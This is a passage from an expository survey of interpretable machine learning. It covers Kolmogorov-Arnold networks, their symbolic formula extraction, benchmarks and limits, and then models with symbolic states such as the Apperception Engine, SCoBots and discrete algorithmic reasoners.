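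Pruning then keeps a node only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge are both bigger than 0.01. But an edge may be large even if nothing later in the network uses its result, so *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up paper, scores edges by working backwards from the output. If a node has a score of 0.5 and its value has a standard deviation of 4, an incoming edge with a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

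To match a curve to a known function f, such as a sine or a logarithm, the software looks for four numbers that make

c × f(ax + b) + d

as close to the curve as possible. The shifts and scales matter because a network has no reason to use the simplest ones. A node that could carry h might carry 2h + 1 instead, with the next curve undoing the change. The software can list the best-fitting candidates for a person to choose from, or take the top one automatically. Further training then adjusts only a, b, c and d.

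Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a [2, 5, 1] KAN. After training with the penalty, four of the five middle nodes do nothing, and pruning leaves a [2, 1, 1] KAN with three edges. The curve for x looks like a sine wave, the curve for y like a parabola, and the curve after the sum like an exponential. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first two give 1 and 1, and the third turns their sum into e² ≈ 7.39. Once the user has replaced the curves and retrained, the error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic and the software prints

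1.0 e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

This example is close to ideal because the data contain no noise, the true formula fits a tiny KAN, and all three functions are familiar. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that an unlucky random starting point could leave the network larger than necessary, and that one function was spread over several edges when the curves had too few intervals.

The plotted curves are the model itself, but the formula is a replacement for it and may be less accurate. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) accepts approximate functions if they explain enough of a curve's variation. Small errors can grow in later layers. If the first two curves above gave a total of 2.1 instead of 2, the exponential would give 8.17, about 10% too high. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) criticises the usual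 practice of matching each curve to a function in isolation. Its method takes the rest of the network into account, and it reports reducing the median test error by up to 99.8%. That best case suggests that matching curves separately can cause large errors.

### Readable but unfamiliar

A KAN can be completely readable without showing the formula a person would write. Liu and colleagues trained one to multiply two numbers, and pruning left a [2, 2, 1] network. Its curves were all straight lines or parabolas, and together they computed

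xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

For inputs of 3 and 4, the first middle node adds 3 and 4 to get 7, and the second adds 9 and 16 to get 25. The outgoing curves give 7²/2 = 24.5 and −25/2 = −12.5, which sum to an output of 12.

A KAN trained on the same task for *KAN 2.0* used a different identity, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12. Both networks are correct, and a person can check every step of either, but someone who didn't already suspect multiplication could easily miss that they are multiplying.

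Sometimes the unfamiliar form is an interesting one. In relativity, two velocities u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Building this by hand from additions and curves took Liu and colleagues five layers, but pruning found a network with two. They explain the result with a known trick:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Two velocities of 0.5 become 0.549 each, which add up to 1.099, and tanh converts this back into 0.8. Physicists call the converted quantity rapidity. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone could discover it by reading a KAN. However, this calculation needs only one middle node, and the smallest network that met their accuracy target had two. That network may have computed the result differently.

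### Multiplication nodes

*KAN 2.0* adds nodes that multiply. Each layer first applies its curves and adds up the results as before. An ordinary node passes its sum on, while a multiplication node takes two of the sums and outputs their product. If the inputs are 3 and 4, two straight-line curves can pass them along unchanged, and the multiplication node returns 12. Such a network, when trained on xy, learned to compute it with a single multiplication node.

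The multiplication nodes have no trainable parameters, so the same penalty and pruning still work. The user chooses how many to include in each layer, which requires a guess about the formula. Later systems use similar nodes. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) describes them as simpler and easier to interpret than sums of squares, and *KAN-SR* (2025) also has units that either add or multiply.

### What the user knows already

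Multiplication nodes don't settle which of several well-fitting functions is the right one. In one *KAN 2.0* experiment, a network learned the kinetic energy of a particle moving close to the speed of light, which in suitable units is

(1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1

The software couldn't identify this curve because it searched only for simple functions. The researchers then assumed the first step was a square and trained a small KAN to find the second. The correct function, x^(−1/2), was among the top five suggestions, but x^(1/2) fitted slightly better. Choosing the correct function required knowing that the energy should grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

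Prior knowledge can also do harm. In another experiment, the researchers trained KANs to predict the stress in a rubber-like material from nine numbers describing how it had been stretched. They started one KAN from the linear law that holds for small deformations. For one component of the stress, its final formula had a loss of 7 × 10⁻³, barely better than the linear law's 10⁻². A KAN that started from random curves led to almost exactly the true formula, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. For a different component, the researchers succeeded after guessing that the determinant, a combination of the nine numbers, would be a useful extra input. They caution that prior knowledge skews such rediscoveries, and present the software mainly as a way to test guesses.

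This reliance on a user puts KANs at a disadvantage in automatic tests. The ICLR version reports that KAN came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for finding formulas from data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility, because a KAN can fit data well even when no simple formula exists. They argue that such benchmarks ignore the value of letting a user watch and correct the search. This is plausible, but they don't test it with independent users.

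### Knots

The best-known demonstration comes from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop bends or stretches. A team at Google DeepMind had trained a network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The team measured which inputs mattered and identified three: λ and the real and imaginary parts, μ_r and μ_i, of a complex number μ. This finding led mathematicians to a formula and then to a new theorem.

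Liu and colleagues gave the same task to a [17, 1, 14] KAN. Seventeen curves feed a single node, and 14 more turn its value into a score for each possible signature. Each curve has three intervals and six spline coefficients, so the 31 curves have 186 coefficients in total. The KAN was right on 81.6% of test knots, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's network of about 300,000 parameters.

That difference in size is weak evidence about KANs, because DeepMind's network was evidently much larger than the task required. Liu and colleagues later added that a lab at Georgia Tech had reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, in public but unpublished work.

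Liu and colleagues picked out the same three inputs by eye from plots that fade out small curves. The plots showed that the signature depended mostly on μ_r and slightly on μ_i and λ. A KAN with only these three inputs reached 78.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 65.0% with μ_r alone and 43.8% with μ_i alone, which supports the KAN's ranking over DeepMind's finding that μ_i mattered most.

Getting a simple formula took more help.

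| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's researchers: λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% |
| [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| One KAN divided by another | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula is a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents, and few people would learn anything from it. Liu and colleagues got something close to the human formula only after assuming a ratio:

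4.76λμ_r / (3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²)

They already knew the answer was a ratio, whereas someone working on an open problem would have had to think of trying one. The last formula in the table also assumes a ratio, but it leaves out μ_i and loses only about five percentage points, so the data don't determine a single formula.

In a second experiment, nobody told the network which quantity to predict. Liu and colleagues shuffled each of the 18 invariants between knots to make fake data, and trained KANs to tell real knots from fake ones. They fixed the last curve as a narrow peak at zero, so the other curves had to add up to about zero for real knots and to something else for most fakes. For example, one group of networks learned

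log μ_r + log λ − log V = 0

where V is another invariant, the cusp volume. If μ_r is 2 and λ is 3, V must be 6. The 200 networks fell into three groups, each with its own relation. One was the dependence of the signature on the other invariants, one was V = μ_r × λ, which is true by definition, and one was a known inequality. Liu and colleagues say plainly that they hadn't discovered anything new yet.

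### Trapped electrons

The physics demonstration concerns Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps electrons so they no longer carry current. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from ones that spread through the material. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to classify simulated states from three models whose mobility edges physicists had already worked out.

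For one of these, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the state's energy, and λ and α set the strength and shape of the material's varying potential. A KAN classified 98.7% of states correctly. It ignored a fourth input that indeed has no effect on the boundary. Most of its curves looked straight or parabolic, so the user allowed only those two kinds and got

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

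This formula is 99.0% accurate. Dividing it by 22.6 makes the λ term match the true one and gives 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41, plus four smaller terms. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user might drop the small terms and round the rest, which would give something close to the true formula. But a user who didn't already know that formula would have little reason to round 2.41 to 2.

A harder model has the boundary E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, where p controls how quickly the links between distant sites weaken. The first KAN was only about 75% accurate, so the user chose a larger one, which reached 98.4%. Automatic matching then produced another nested formula of sines, arctangents and exponentials, with 97.1% accuracy. Replacing curves by hand gave two shorter formulas. One assumed that p enters through cosh and was 96.6% accurate, and the other assumed squares throughout and was 95.4% accurate. The true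 formula is 98.6% accurate. The assumption about cosh was correct, but the formula it produced contains a squared term multiplied by 2,572 and looks nothing like the true boundary.

The user in these examples is a hypothetical student, Alice. Liu and colleagues made her decisions already knowing the right answers, so the examples show one way to work with KANs but are weak evidence that a real student would succeed. Physicists have since tried the approach on related problems, and *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) uses a KAN with just 25 edges.

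### Accuracy claims

Liu and colleagues also claim that KANs can be more accurate than ordinary networks. They prove that if a function has a KAN representation with smooth enough curves, cubic splines can approximate it with an error of at most

C × G⁻⁴

where C is a constant that depends on the function. Doubling the number of intervals then divides the bound by 16, however many inputs the function has. In one test, the typical error fell more slowly, by a factor of about 8 for each doubling, probably because of larger errors at the edges of the data.

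On five test functions, KANs improved much faster with added parameters than ordinary networks did. The test favoured KANs, because the researchers had chosen functions with smooth KAN representations and knew which network shapes would suit them. A harder test used 15 special functions from mathematics and physics with no known smooth KAN representation. The best KAN had a lower error than the best ordinary network on all 15, by factors of about 1.2 to 330. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network performed about equally well on average.

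The most striking result was for the Poisson equation, a standard differential equation in physics. A KAN with about 100 parameters had an error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary network with about 10,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to ordinary networks, because the solution was a short formula made of sines. The ICLR version adds that the theoretical rate of improvement depends on a particular training algorithm and on refining the splines, and that readers shouldn't take the result as an immediate practical gain.

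Training was also about ten times slower than for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, partly because every edge has a different function and chips work best when they apply one function to many numbers. The faster software in *KAN 2.0* cut the time to train a [4, 100, 100, 100, 1] KAN for 100 steps from a whole day on a CPU to 20 seconds, or less than one second on a GPU. KANs were still slower than ordinary networks, especially at large sizes.

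A large KAN is hard to read even if it is fast. The [4, 100, 100, 100, 1] network has 20,500 curves, and someone who recognised every curve would still have to work out what they compute together. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that a KAN may be interpretable only when it is fairly small.

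## Limits of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The examples that made KANs well known were mostly small problems that could be described by smooth formulas. On other tasks, most comparisons with ordinary networks have shown no consistent gain in accuracy. KANs also become harder to read as they grow.

### Equal parameters and equal compute

The result of comparing a KAN with an ordinary network depends on what the researchers hold equal. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) gives formulas for the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic in each. By these formulas, an edge function with five cubic intervals has 11 parameters and takes 262 operations to compute, compared with one parameter and 2 operations for an ordinary weight. A KAN with as many parameters as an ordinary network therefore does about 12 times as much arithmetic.

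The researchers ran each comparison twice, once with equal parameter counts and once with equal compute. For each task, they trained networks of many sizes, most with one or two hidden layers, and compared the best results at each size.

| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning sets | 8 | Ordinary networks better on 6, KANs on 1, 1 about equal |
| Images | 8 | Ordinary networks better on all |
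| Audio | 2 | Ordinary networks better on both |
| Text | 2 | Ordinary networks better on 1, no clear winner on the other |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KANs better on 7 |
| Formulas, equal compute | 8 | KANs better on 2, ordinary networks on 1, 5 about equal |

KANs had a clear lead only in fitting formulas, and most of that lead disappeared at equal compute. The formulas came from the original KAN paper, so the choice of tasks may have favoured KANs. But the results cover only small networks from 2024 with the original splines, and later variants may perform differently.

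### Splines in ordinary networks

Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks learned splines as activation functions. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formula tasks, but the splines helped very little on images.

A KAN layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 learned curves, one for each edge. An ordinary layer could instead use only 100 curves, one for each input, and combine the results with 10,000 plain weights. In tests on image and machine-learning datasets, the two arrangements had similar accuracy. The benefit on formulas therefore seems to come from having learned curves at all, rather than from putting one on every edge. This weakens the argument that KANs are more accurate more than the argument that they are more readable, since dense weights would make the 100 curves hard to turn into a formula.

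Yu and colleagues also questioned the claim that KANs are less prone to forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones. They trained KANs and ordinary networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. In the largest pair matched for compute, both networks ended with about 95% accuracy on the last group. The ordinary network got 50% on the first group and 55% on the second, while the KAN got 0% on both.

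The original claim came from functions of one variable, where each new task used a different part of the input range and so changed a different part of the spline. Images of different digits use the same range of pixel brightness, so training on new digits probably overwrites the parts of the splines that earlier digits shaped.

### Later comparisons

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical review by Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025), also concludes that KANs outperform ordinary networks only at finding formulas. Their explanation is that splines suit smooth mathematical functions better than images, which have sharp edges. They also report that KANs train 1.36 to 100 times more slowly. The review combines earlier comparisons, so it isn't independent evidence, but two studies in physics and engineering report similar results.

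Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2025), in *KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks*, trained KANs and ordinary networks to distinguish two ways of producing a Higgs boson, using 22 measurements from each simulated collision. The best KAN and the best ordinary network each had a 90.8% chance of ranking a random event of one kind above a random event of the other. KANs did not use parameters more efficiently, since an ordinary network with 193 parameters did about as well as a KAN with 556.

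KANs looked better in a study of aerodynamics, at least among small models. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) predicted the air pressure at points along a wing section from the speed, the angle and the position. Their best KAN had 6,875 parameters and an average error of 0.0137. An ordinary network had a lower error, 0.0085, but used 725,249 parameters. Ordinary networks shrunk to a similar size to the KAN were usually slightly worse than it. However, the researchers had tuned the KAN over thousands of settings, while the small ordinary networks were cut-down versions of the large one.

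The KAN was also much harder to train. Of 2,472 randomly chosen settings, only 312 produced a working model. The rest failed mostly because the updates during training grew out of control. Some random starting points gave poor results even with good settings, whereas the ordinary network was fairly stable.

This KAN's small parameter count doesn't make it easy to read either, because its 6,875 parameters define about 1,375 curves, each a polynomial with five coefficients.

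### Is the theorem relevant?

In 1989, Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in a paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant" that the theorem's inner curves can be too irregular for a network to learn. Věra Kůrková replied in *Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant* (1991) that a network only needs to approximate the curves, and that good enough approximations still give a result close to the target function. Recent work such as *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate Neural Network Learning* (2024) cites both papers.

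The inner functions are irregular because they have to encode the inputs. As *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (2025) explains, they give each combination of inputs a unique code, and the outer function turns that code into the right answer. A simplified version interleaves decimal digits. One inner function turns x = 0.12 into 0.1020, and another turns y = 0.34 into 0.0304. Their sum, 0.1324, contains every digit of both inputs.

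But the outer function then has to jump even if the target is smooth. A sum of 0.1394 encodes x = 0.19 and y = 0.34, while the nearby sum 0.1404 encodes x = 0.10 and y = 0.44. The inner functions jump too, from 0.1090 at x = 0.19 to 0.2000 at x = 0.20. The theorem's own functions are continuous, but they can be extremely rough.

Mathematicians have found ways to limit the roughness. *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Actor and Knepley, 2017) builds on a 1967 proof that the inner curves can always be chosen with slopes no steeper than 1, although they can still have sharp corners.

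In general, the curves can't all be smooth. *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation* (2024) explains why by counting derivatives. At any point, a smooth function of three variables has 364 independent derivatives up to order 11, counting its value. The theorem's network for three inputs has 28 curves, and each supplies 12 such numbers, for a total of 336, which is too few to match every possible function. Adding curves only raises the order at which the shortfall appears.

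This limit applies to exact representation, so it doesn't refute Kůrková. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) gives an approximate version whose inner curves are smooth and always increasing. Liu and colleagues assume that extra layers will make smooth curves possible. That is a reasonable assumption for many functions in science, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

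The theorem gives even less reason to expect the networks to be readable. Actor and Knepley point out that the inner curves can be the same for every target function. In such a network, only the outer curves would depend on the data, so studying the inner curves would reveal nothing about it.

### A million curves

A KAN layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1 million edge functions. Inspecting just this one layer, at one second per function, would take a person about 35 eight-hour days.

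Even a recognisable curve may explain little if its input has no clear meaning. Suppose an edge in the second layer computes h². If h is the speed of a car, the curve shows that something grows with the square of speed, as braking distance does. But if h is the sum of 1,000 curves applied to 1,000 pixels, the reader learns only that the network squares an unnamed quantity. Finding out what h represents is the same problem as finding out what a neuron in a dense network represents.

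This quickly became a problem in the particle-physics study. The single-layer KAN had 22 curves, one for each named measurement. Most resembled the log-likelihood ratio for that measurement, which shows how strongly a given value favours one kind of event over the other. The network's accuracy was 81.5%, about 1.5 percentage points below that of deeper KANs.

A KAN with 45 middle nodes had 1,035 curves, which Erdmann and colleagues found difficult to interpret. Even with three middle nodes, each measurement had three curves, and their sizes no longer directly showed how important the measurement was. A readable model may be worth losing 1.5 points, but a single-layer KAN is just a generalized additive model.

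### Whether the readout is stable

If two training runs on the same data give different formulas, a scientist can't treat either one as a discovery. One cause is that different functions can be almost identical over the range of the data. For example, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003 between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, but at x = 3 they equal −0.99 and −3.5. A tiny change in the learned curve could affect which one the software picks.

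*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* tested this on ten physics equations, using a library of 25 functions. On one equation, the usual curve-by-curve method had an average squared error of 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, so the results varied widely between runs. The paper's alternative inserts each candidate function into the network, retrains briefly and keeps the one that gives the lowest overall error. This reduced the average to 0.74 and the standard deviation to 0.39.

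When the researchers varied the network's width and other training settings, the alternative had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, the usual matching did best, but only when the original network used a different kind of curve instead of splines. The researchers turned off the software's optional preference for simpler functions; leaving it on might have made the usual method more consistent.

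These results mainly concern prediction error. The paper reports that the alternative's formulas were more consistent, but doesn't measure how often they agreed, and two formulas with equally low error can disagree outside the data. It didn't test heavy noise either, so it remains uncertain how stable formulas from noisy measurements are. The method also requires a lot of compute, because trying 25 functions for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per edge, or 2.5 billion for a layer with a million edges.

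Correlated inputs cause a different kind of instability. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, x, and the correct output is 2x. A KAN could use 2x from the first sensor and nothing from the second, the reverse, or x from each. All three give the same predictions, but a reader would draw different conclusions from their curves about which sensor matters. The usual sparsity penalty favours using just one sensor but is the same for either, so which one the network uses may depend on its random starting point.

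Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but weaker correlations can also affect a KAN's curves. Erdmann and colleagues found that some curves in their single-layer KAN differed from the log-likelihood ratios, and attributed this to correlations between measurements. A curve therefore shows how the model uses an input alongside the others, which may differ from the information that input provides on its own.

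### Inside transformers

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes KAN layers as drop-in replacements for MLPs in transformers and other networks, and says they improve interpretability. *FlashKAT* (2025) gives a less optimistic assessment for transformers, because KANs have extra parameters and slow splines, and large ones train unstably. Some newer versions reduce this overhead by sharing each curve among a group of channels and keeping ordinary dense weights, but they no longer have a separate curve on every edge.

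Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested both readability and performance. They replaced the MLPs in a six-layer transformer with spline KAN layers and trained it on short conversations with a fictional fish. Each KAN layer had one curve for every pairing of 384 input and 384 output channels, or 884,736 curves across the six layers. They reconstructed every curve and tried to match the 50 most active in each layer to one of six simple functions, such as a cubic.

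| Intervals per curve | Active curves that matched | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

The high score in the first row comes largely from using very simple splines. A cubic spline with two intervals has five free parameters and a cubic has four, so a good match is almost guaranteed. About 63% of the most active curves matched even before training. Alves and Vicente say these matches don't identify symbolic laws. They describe the three losses as comparable, but the last is 29% higher than the first, so the networks with more complicated curves may also have trained less well.

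The curves did help the researchers find parts they could remove. Deleting the least active 20 to 25% barely increased the loss, and choosing them required no extra data. But the researchers could prune about as much of an ordinary MLP by removing its least active neurons.

Two KAN variants with shared curves and two kinds of ordinary MLP all scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would give 50%. The spline version, whose individual curves the researchers had analysed, scored about 59% on a shorter version of the test, compared with about 63% for the others. It had fewer parameters, which may explain part of the difference. In a larger test, based on a single training run, a transformer with a tiny network on each edge had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary transformer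 with the same number of parameters.

None of this shows that a language model with KAN layers is easier to understand than an ordinary one. Alves and Vicente can plot exactly how channel 17 affects channel 203, but they don't establish what either channel represents, and they note that claims about circuits would need separate interventions to support them.

Their tests don't examine one possible advantage of KANs. Rotating the residual stream is harmless in a dense transformer but generally not in a KAN transformer, because a KAN layer applies a different curve to each channel. Training can therefore favor one set of channels over another, though this doesn't ensure that a person could name them. Researchers could test whether the channels are easier to interpret by asking people or language models to describe those of matched KAN and ordinary transformers, then checking the descriptions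 on new text.

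## Symbolic state

A model with a symbolic state stores the information it carries from one step to the next as discrete, named items, such as `locked(door)`. The names indicate what the items mean, whereas a Kolmogorov-Arnold network can show exactly how a number changes without showing what the number stands for.

Researchers disagree on what "symbolic" means, and Lorello and Lippi review several definitions in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, required symbols to be arbitrary (the word "key" looks nothing like a key) and to combine into larger expressions. Other researchers add that a system must develop its symbols' meanings without outside guidance. This requirement would exclude any model whose designers chose the items in its state, although familiar names make a state easy to read.

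For interpretability, two equations give a practical definition:

s_t = U(s_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = P(s_t)

Here s_t is the state after step t, x_t is the new input and y_t is the output. U is the update rule and P is the predictor. The state must consist of discrete, named items, and P must receive only those items. Earlier steps can then affect the output only through the state. For a model that closes nested brackets, the state might be a single whole number, the current depth.

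### A key and a door

Suppose an agent moves around a grid. It starts in column 2 of row 3 with a key, and a locked door is in column 4 of the same row. The state is a set of three facts: `at(agent, 2, 3)`, `has(key)` and `locked(door)`. Any statement not in the set is false.

The input at each step is an action. The update rule changes the agent's position when the agent moves, and deletes `locked(door)` if the agent has the key and tries to unlock the door from an adjacent cell. The predictor outputs whether the agent could now step into the doorway, which is true if the agent is next to the door and the door is unlocked.

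| Step | Action | State afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | `at(agent, 2, 3)`, `has(key)`, `locked(door)` | No |
| 1 | Move right | `at(agent, 3, 3)`, `has(key)`, `locked(door)` | No |
| 2 | Unlock | `at(agent, 3, 3)`, `has(key)` | Yes |
| 2, without the key | Unlock | `at(agent, 3, 3)`, `locked(door)` | No |

The last row shows an intervention that deletes `has(key)` after step 1. The same action no longer unlocks the door, and the answer changes to no. This confirms that the model's answer depends on `has(key)`.

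A concept bottleneck model uses the same idea without memory, so its concepts depend only on the current input. Correcting a bird's wing colour changes one prediction, whereas deleting the key from a symbolic state can affect every later step. The deletion lasts only if the model relies on its memory, because an encoder that detects the key again in each new image would restore the fact.

Items in a symbolic state can describe properties of a single object, such as a bird's "black wings", and also relations between objects, such as "next to". Relations make the state more expressive but longer, since ten objects form 45 pairs.

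### Rules that people can read

A readable state doesn't guarantee a readable model. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) compare models by whether the state and the update rule are symbolic. If only the state is symbolic, people can see which state the model is in but not why it moved there. For models that work from images, it also matters whether people can read the encoder, which turns pixels into facts.

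The Apperception Engine has both a symbolic state and symbolic rules. It constructs a theory that explains a sequence of sensor readings, and can then use the theory to predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones or fill in gaps.

Suppose a light repeats the pattern on, off, off. No rule about the visible facts alone can predict it, because after "off" the next reading is sometimes "off" and sometimes "on". The engine can solve this kind of problem by inventing a hidden property. Here a property with three values, p1, p2 and p3, is enough:

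- If p1 holds now, p2 holds next. After p2 comes p3, and after p3 comes p1.
- The light is on during p1 and off during p2 and p3.
- Exactly one of p1, p2 and p3 holds at any time.

A fact stays true until a new fact contradicts it, so the theory needs rules only for what changes. When p2 becomes true, the last line of the theory removes p1. Nobody named these values, but the rules make their role clear. Hundreds of invented properties would be much harder to understand. Evans and colleagues accept that large learned programs are less readable, but expect even those to be easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

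The researchers tested the engine on simple cellular automata (rows of cells that change by fixed rules), rhythms and nursery tunes, sequence puzzles from intelligence tests, and tasks that involved objects disappearing from view or combining different senses. It clearly outperformed neural networks, and matched human performance on the sequence puzzles. It did worse when they switched off any of its four "unity conditions", which require the parts of a theory to fit together.

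The problems were very small, with less than 300 bits in each sequence, about as much as 37 characters of plain text. The engine had no encoder and needed readings that were already discrete facts. For the letter puzzles, the researchers also supplied the order of the alphabet. The results show that a program can learn a fully readable model of a short, clean sequence, but learning one from video would be much harder.

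Latplan, as Lorello and Lippi describe it, learns from pairs of images taken before and after an action. A neural encoder turns each image into a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action becomes a set of facts to add and a set to remove. Ordinary planning software can then search for a sequence of actions that leads from one image to another.

However, the facts have no names. An action might add fact 7 and remove fact 12, and someone then has to find out what these facts represent. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Latplan and similar systems for needing probes to connect their states to known concepts. Although Latplan's state is discrete, reading it takes the same post-hoc work as reading a dense network.

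### Running algorithms on graphs

A discrete state can also make it possible to prove how a neural network will behave. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks to carry out classic algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. One of the algorithms finds the shortest route from a starting node to every other node.

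Each node and edge in the model has one of a few possible states, such as "reached" or "not reached". At each step, every node selects one neighbour and receives a message that depends on discrete states. A small neural network then determines the node's next state.

Road lengths don't fit into a few discrete states, so the model stores them separately. It can use a length only to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority, and can change a length only through simple operations such as adding two lengths. The lengths bypass the discrete state, but the design restricts them to a few uses that people can check.

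After training on graphs of up to 16 nodes, the networks got every node right on all six algorithms when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On shortest paths in the largest graphs, an earlier network got 84.5% of nodes right but solved essentially no graph completely. Without their discrete states, the new networks did no better than the earlier ones.

A finite set of states makes it possible to prove that a network will succeed on every graph, which perfect test scores can't do. If a node can be in any of five states and receive any of five messages, checking all 25 combinations covers every node in a graph of any size. The update rule is a neural network, but it has so few possible inputs that people can list its output for each one. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the transitions of their trained models in this way, along with the rule for choosing a neighbour.

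This is much stronger evidence than ablation, which tests only the inputs a researcher tries. But the training was heavily supervised, using the correct state of the algorithm at every step. The researchers also took the number of steps from the original algorithm instead of having the model decide when to stop. Their networks therefore reproduced known algorithms.

### Atari games through objects

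In most tasks, nobody can supply the correct state at every step. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents for nine Atari games using the game score as the reward. They call these agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations, including distances and speeds, and a small network chooses an action from these values. Once the network was trained, the researchers converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the ball is above the paddle.

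SCoBots use only the last few frames, which is enough to calculate an object's speed. But if a key disappeared from the screen when the agent picked it up, the agent would soon have no record of holding it. SCoBots are concept bottlenecks with relations and a short history, and they don't build up a state over a whole game.

SCoBots' scores were similar to or better than those of ordinary agents that worked from pixels, and their readable relations exposed a problem with the game *Pong*. The computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, an ordinary agent with a high score couldn't catch the ball. Maps of the pixels that mattered to that agent had suggested sensible reasons for its actions. The researchers corrected the problem in the SCoBot by removing the distance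 between the two paddles from its list of relations and retraining it.

These SCoBots got their object lists from software that extracts them from the game, so the comparison with agents that had only pixels was uneven. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) added a learned object detector and replaced the decision tree with if-then rules. The table gives average scores over five test games, using the settings that gave the complete system its best result in each game.

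| Objects | Choice of action | *Pong* | *Boxing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Correct list | If-then rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | If-then rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None, pixels only | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

An agent whose steps after the detector are all readable scores only two points lower than an agent that works from pixels in *Pong*, but almost 40 points lower in *Boxing*. Most of the loss in *Boxing* comes from the detector, because the rules do nearly as well as the network when the list of objects is correct. Errors from the two stages also add up.

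The *Pong* result depended on people choosing the relations. With the full list, the same kind of system scored −7.6, although a neural network using that list scored 16.8. In a third game, *Skiing*, the detector mistook many trees for the player, so the agent's state was clear and precise but described the screen incorrectly.

### A world model with known rules

A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings will change in response to its actions. Andreoni and colleagues presented one in October 2026 that has a symbolic state for grid games. In their hardest game, the agent must step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the next room. The state has 810 values, one for each of six concepts in every cell of a 9 by 15 grid. Each value is a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so the state is discrete only once training has pushed the values to the extremes.

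People write all of the update rules, such as one that moves the agent one cell unless a wall or closed door is in the way. Only the encoder learns, and it calculates each cell's values from that cell's own 8 by 8 pixels, so a "wall" value can't carry information about pixels elsewhere in the image.

For each recorded game, the encoder gets three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, stepped on lava or opened the door. It gets no labels for individual cells, but the rules limit what those cells can contain. If the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell to its right must contain a wall or a closed door. If it lands on lava instead, that cell must contain lava.

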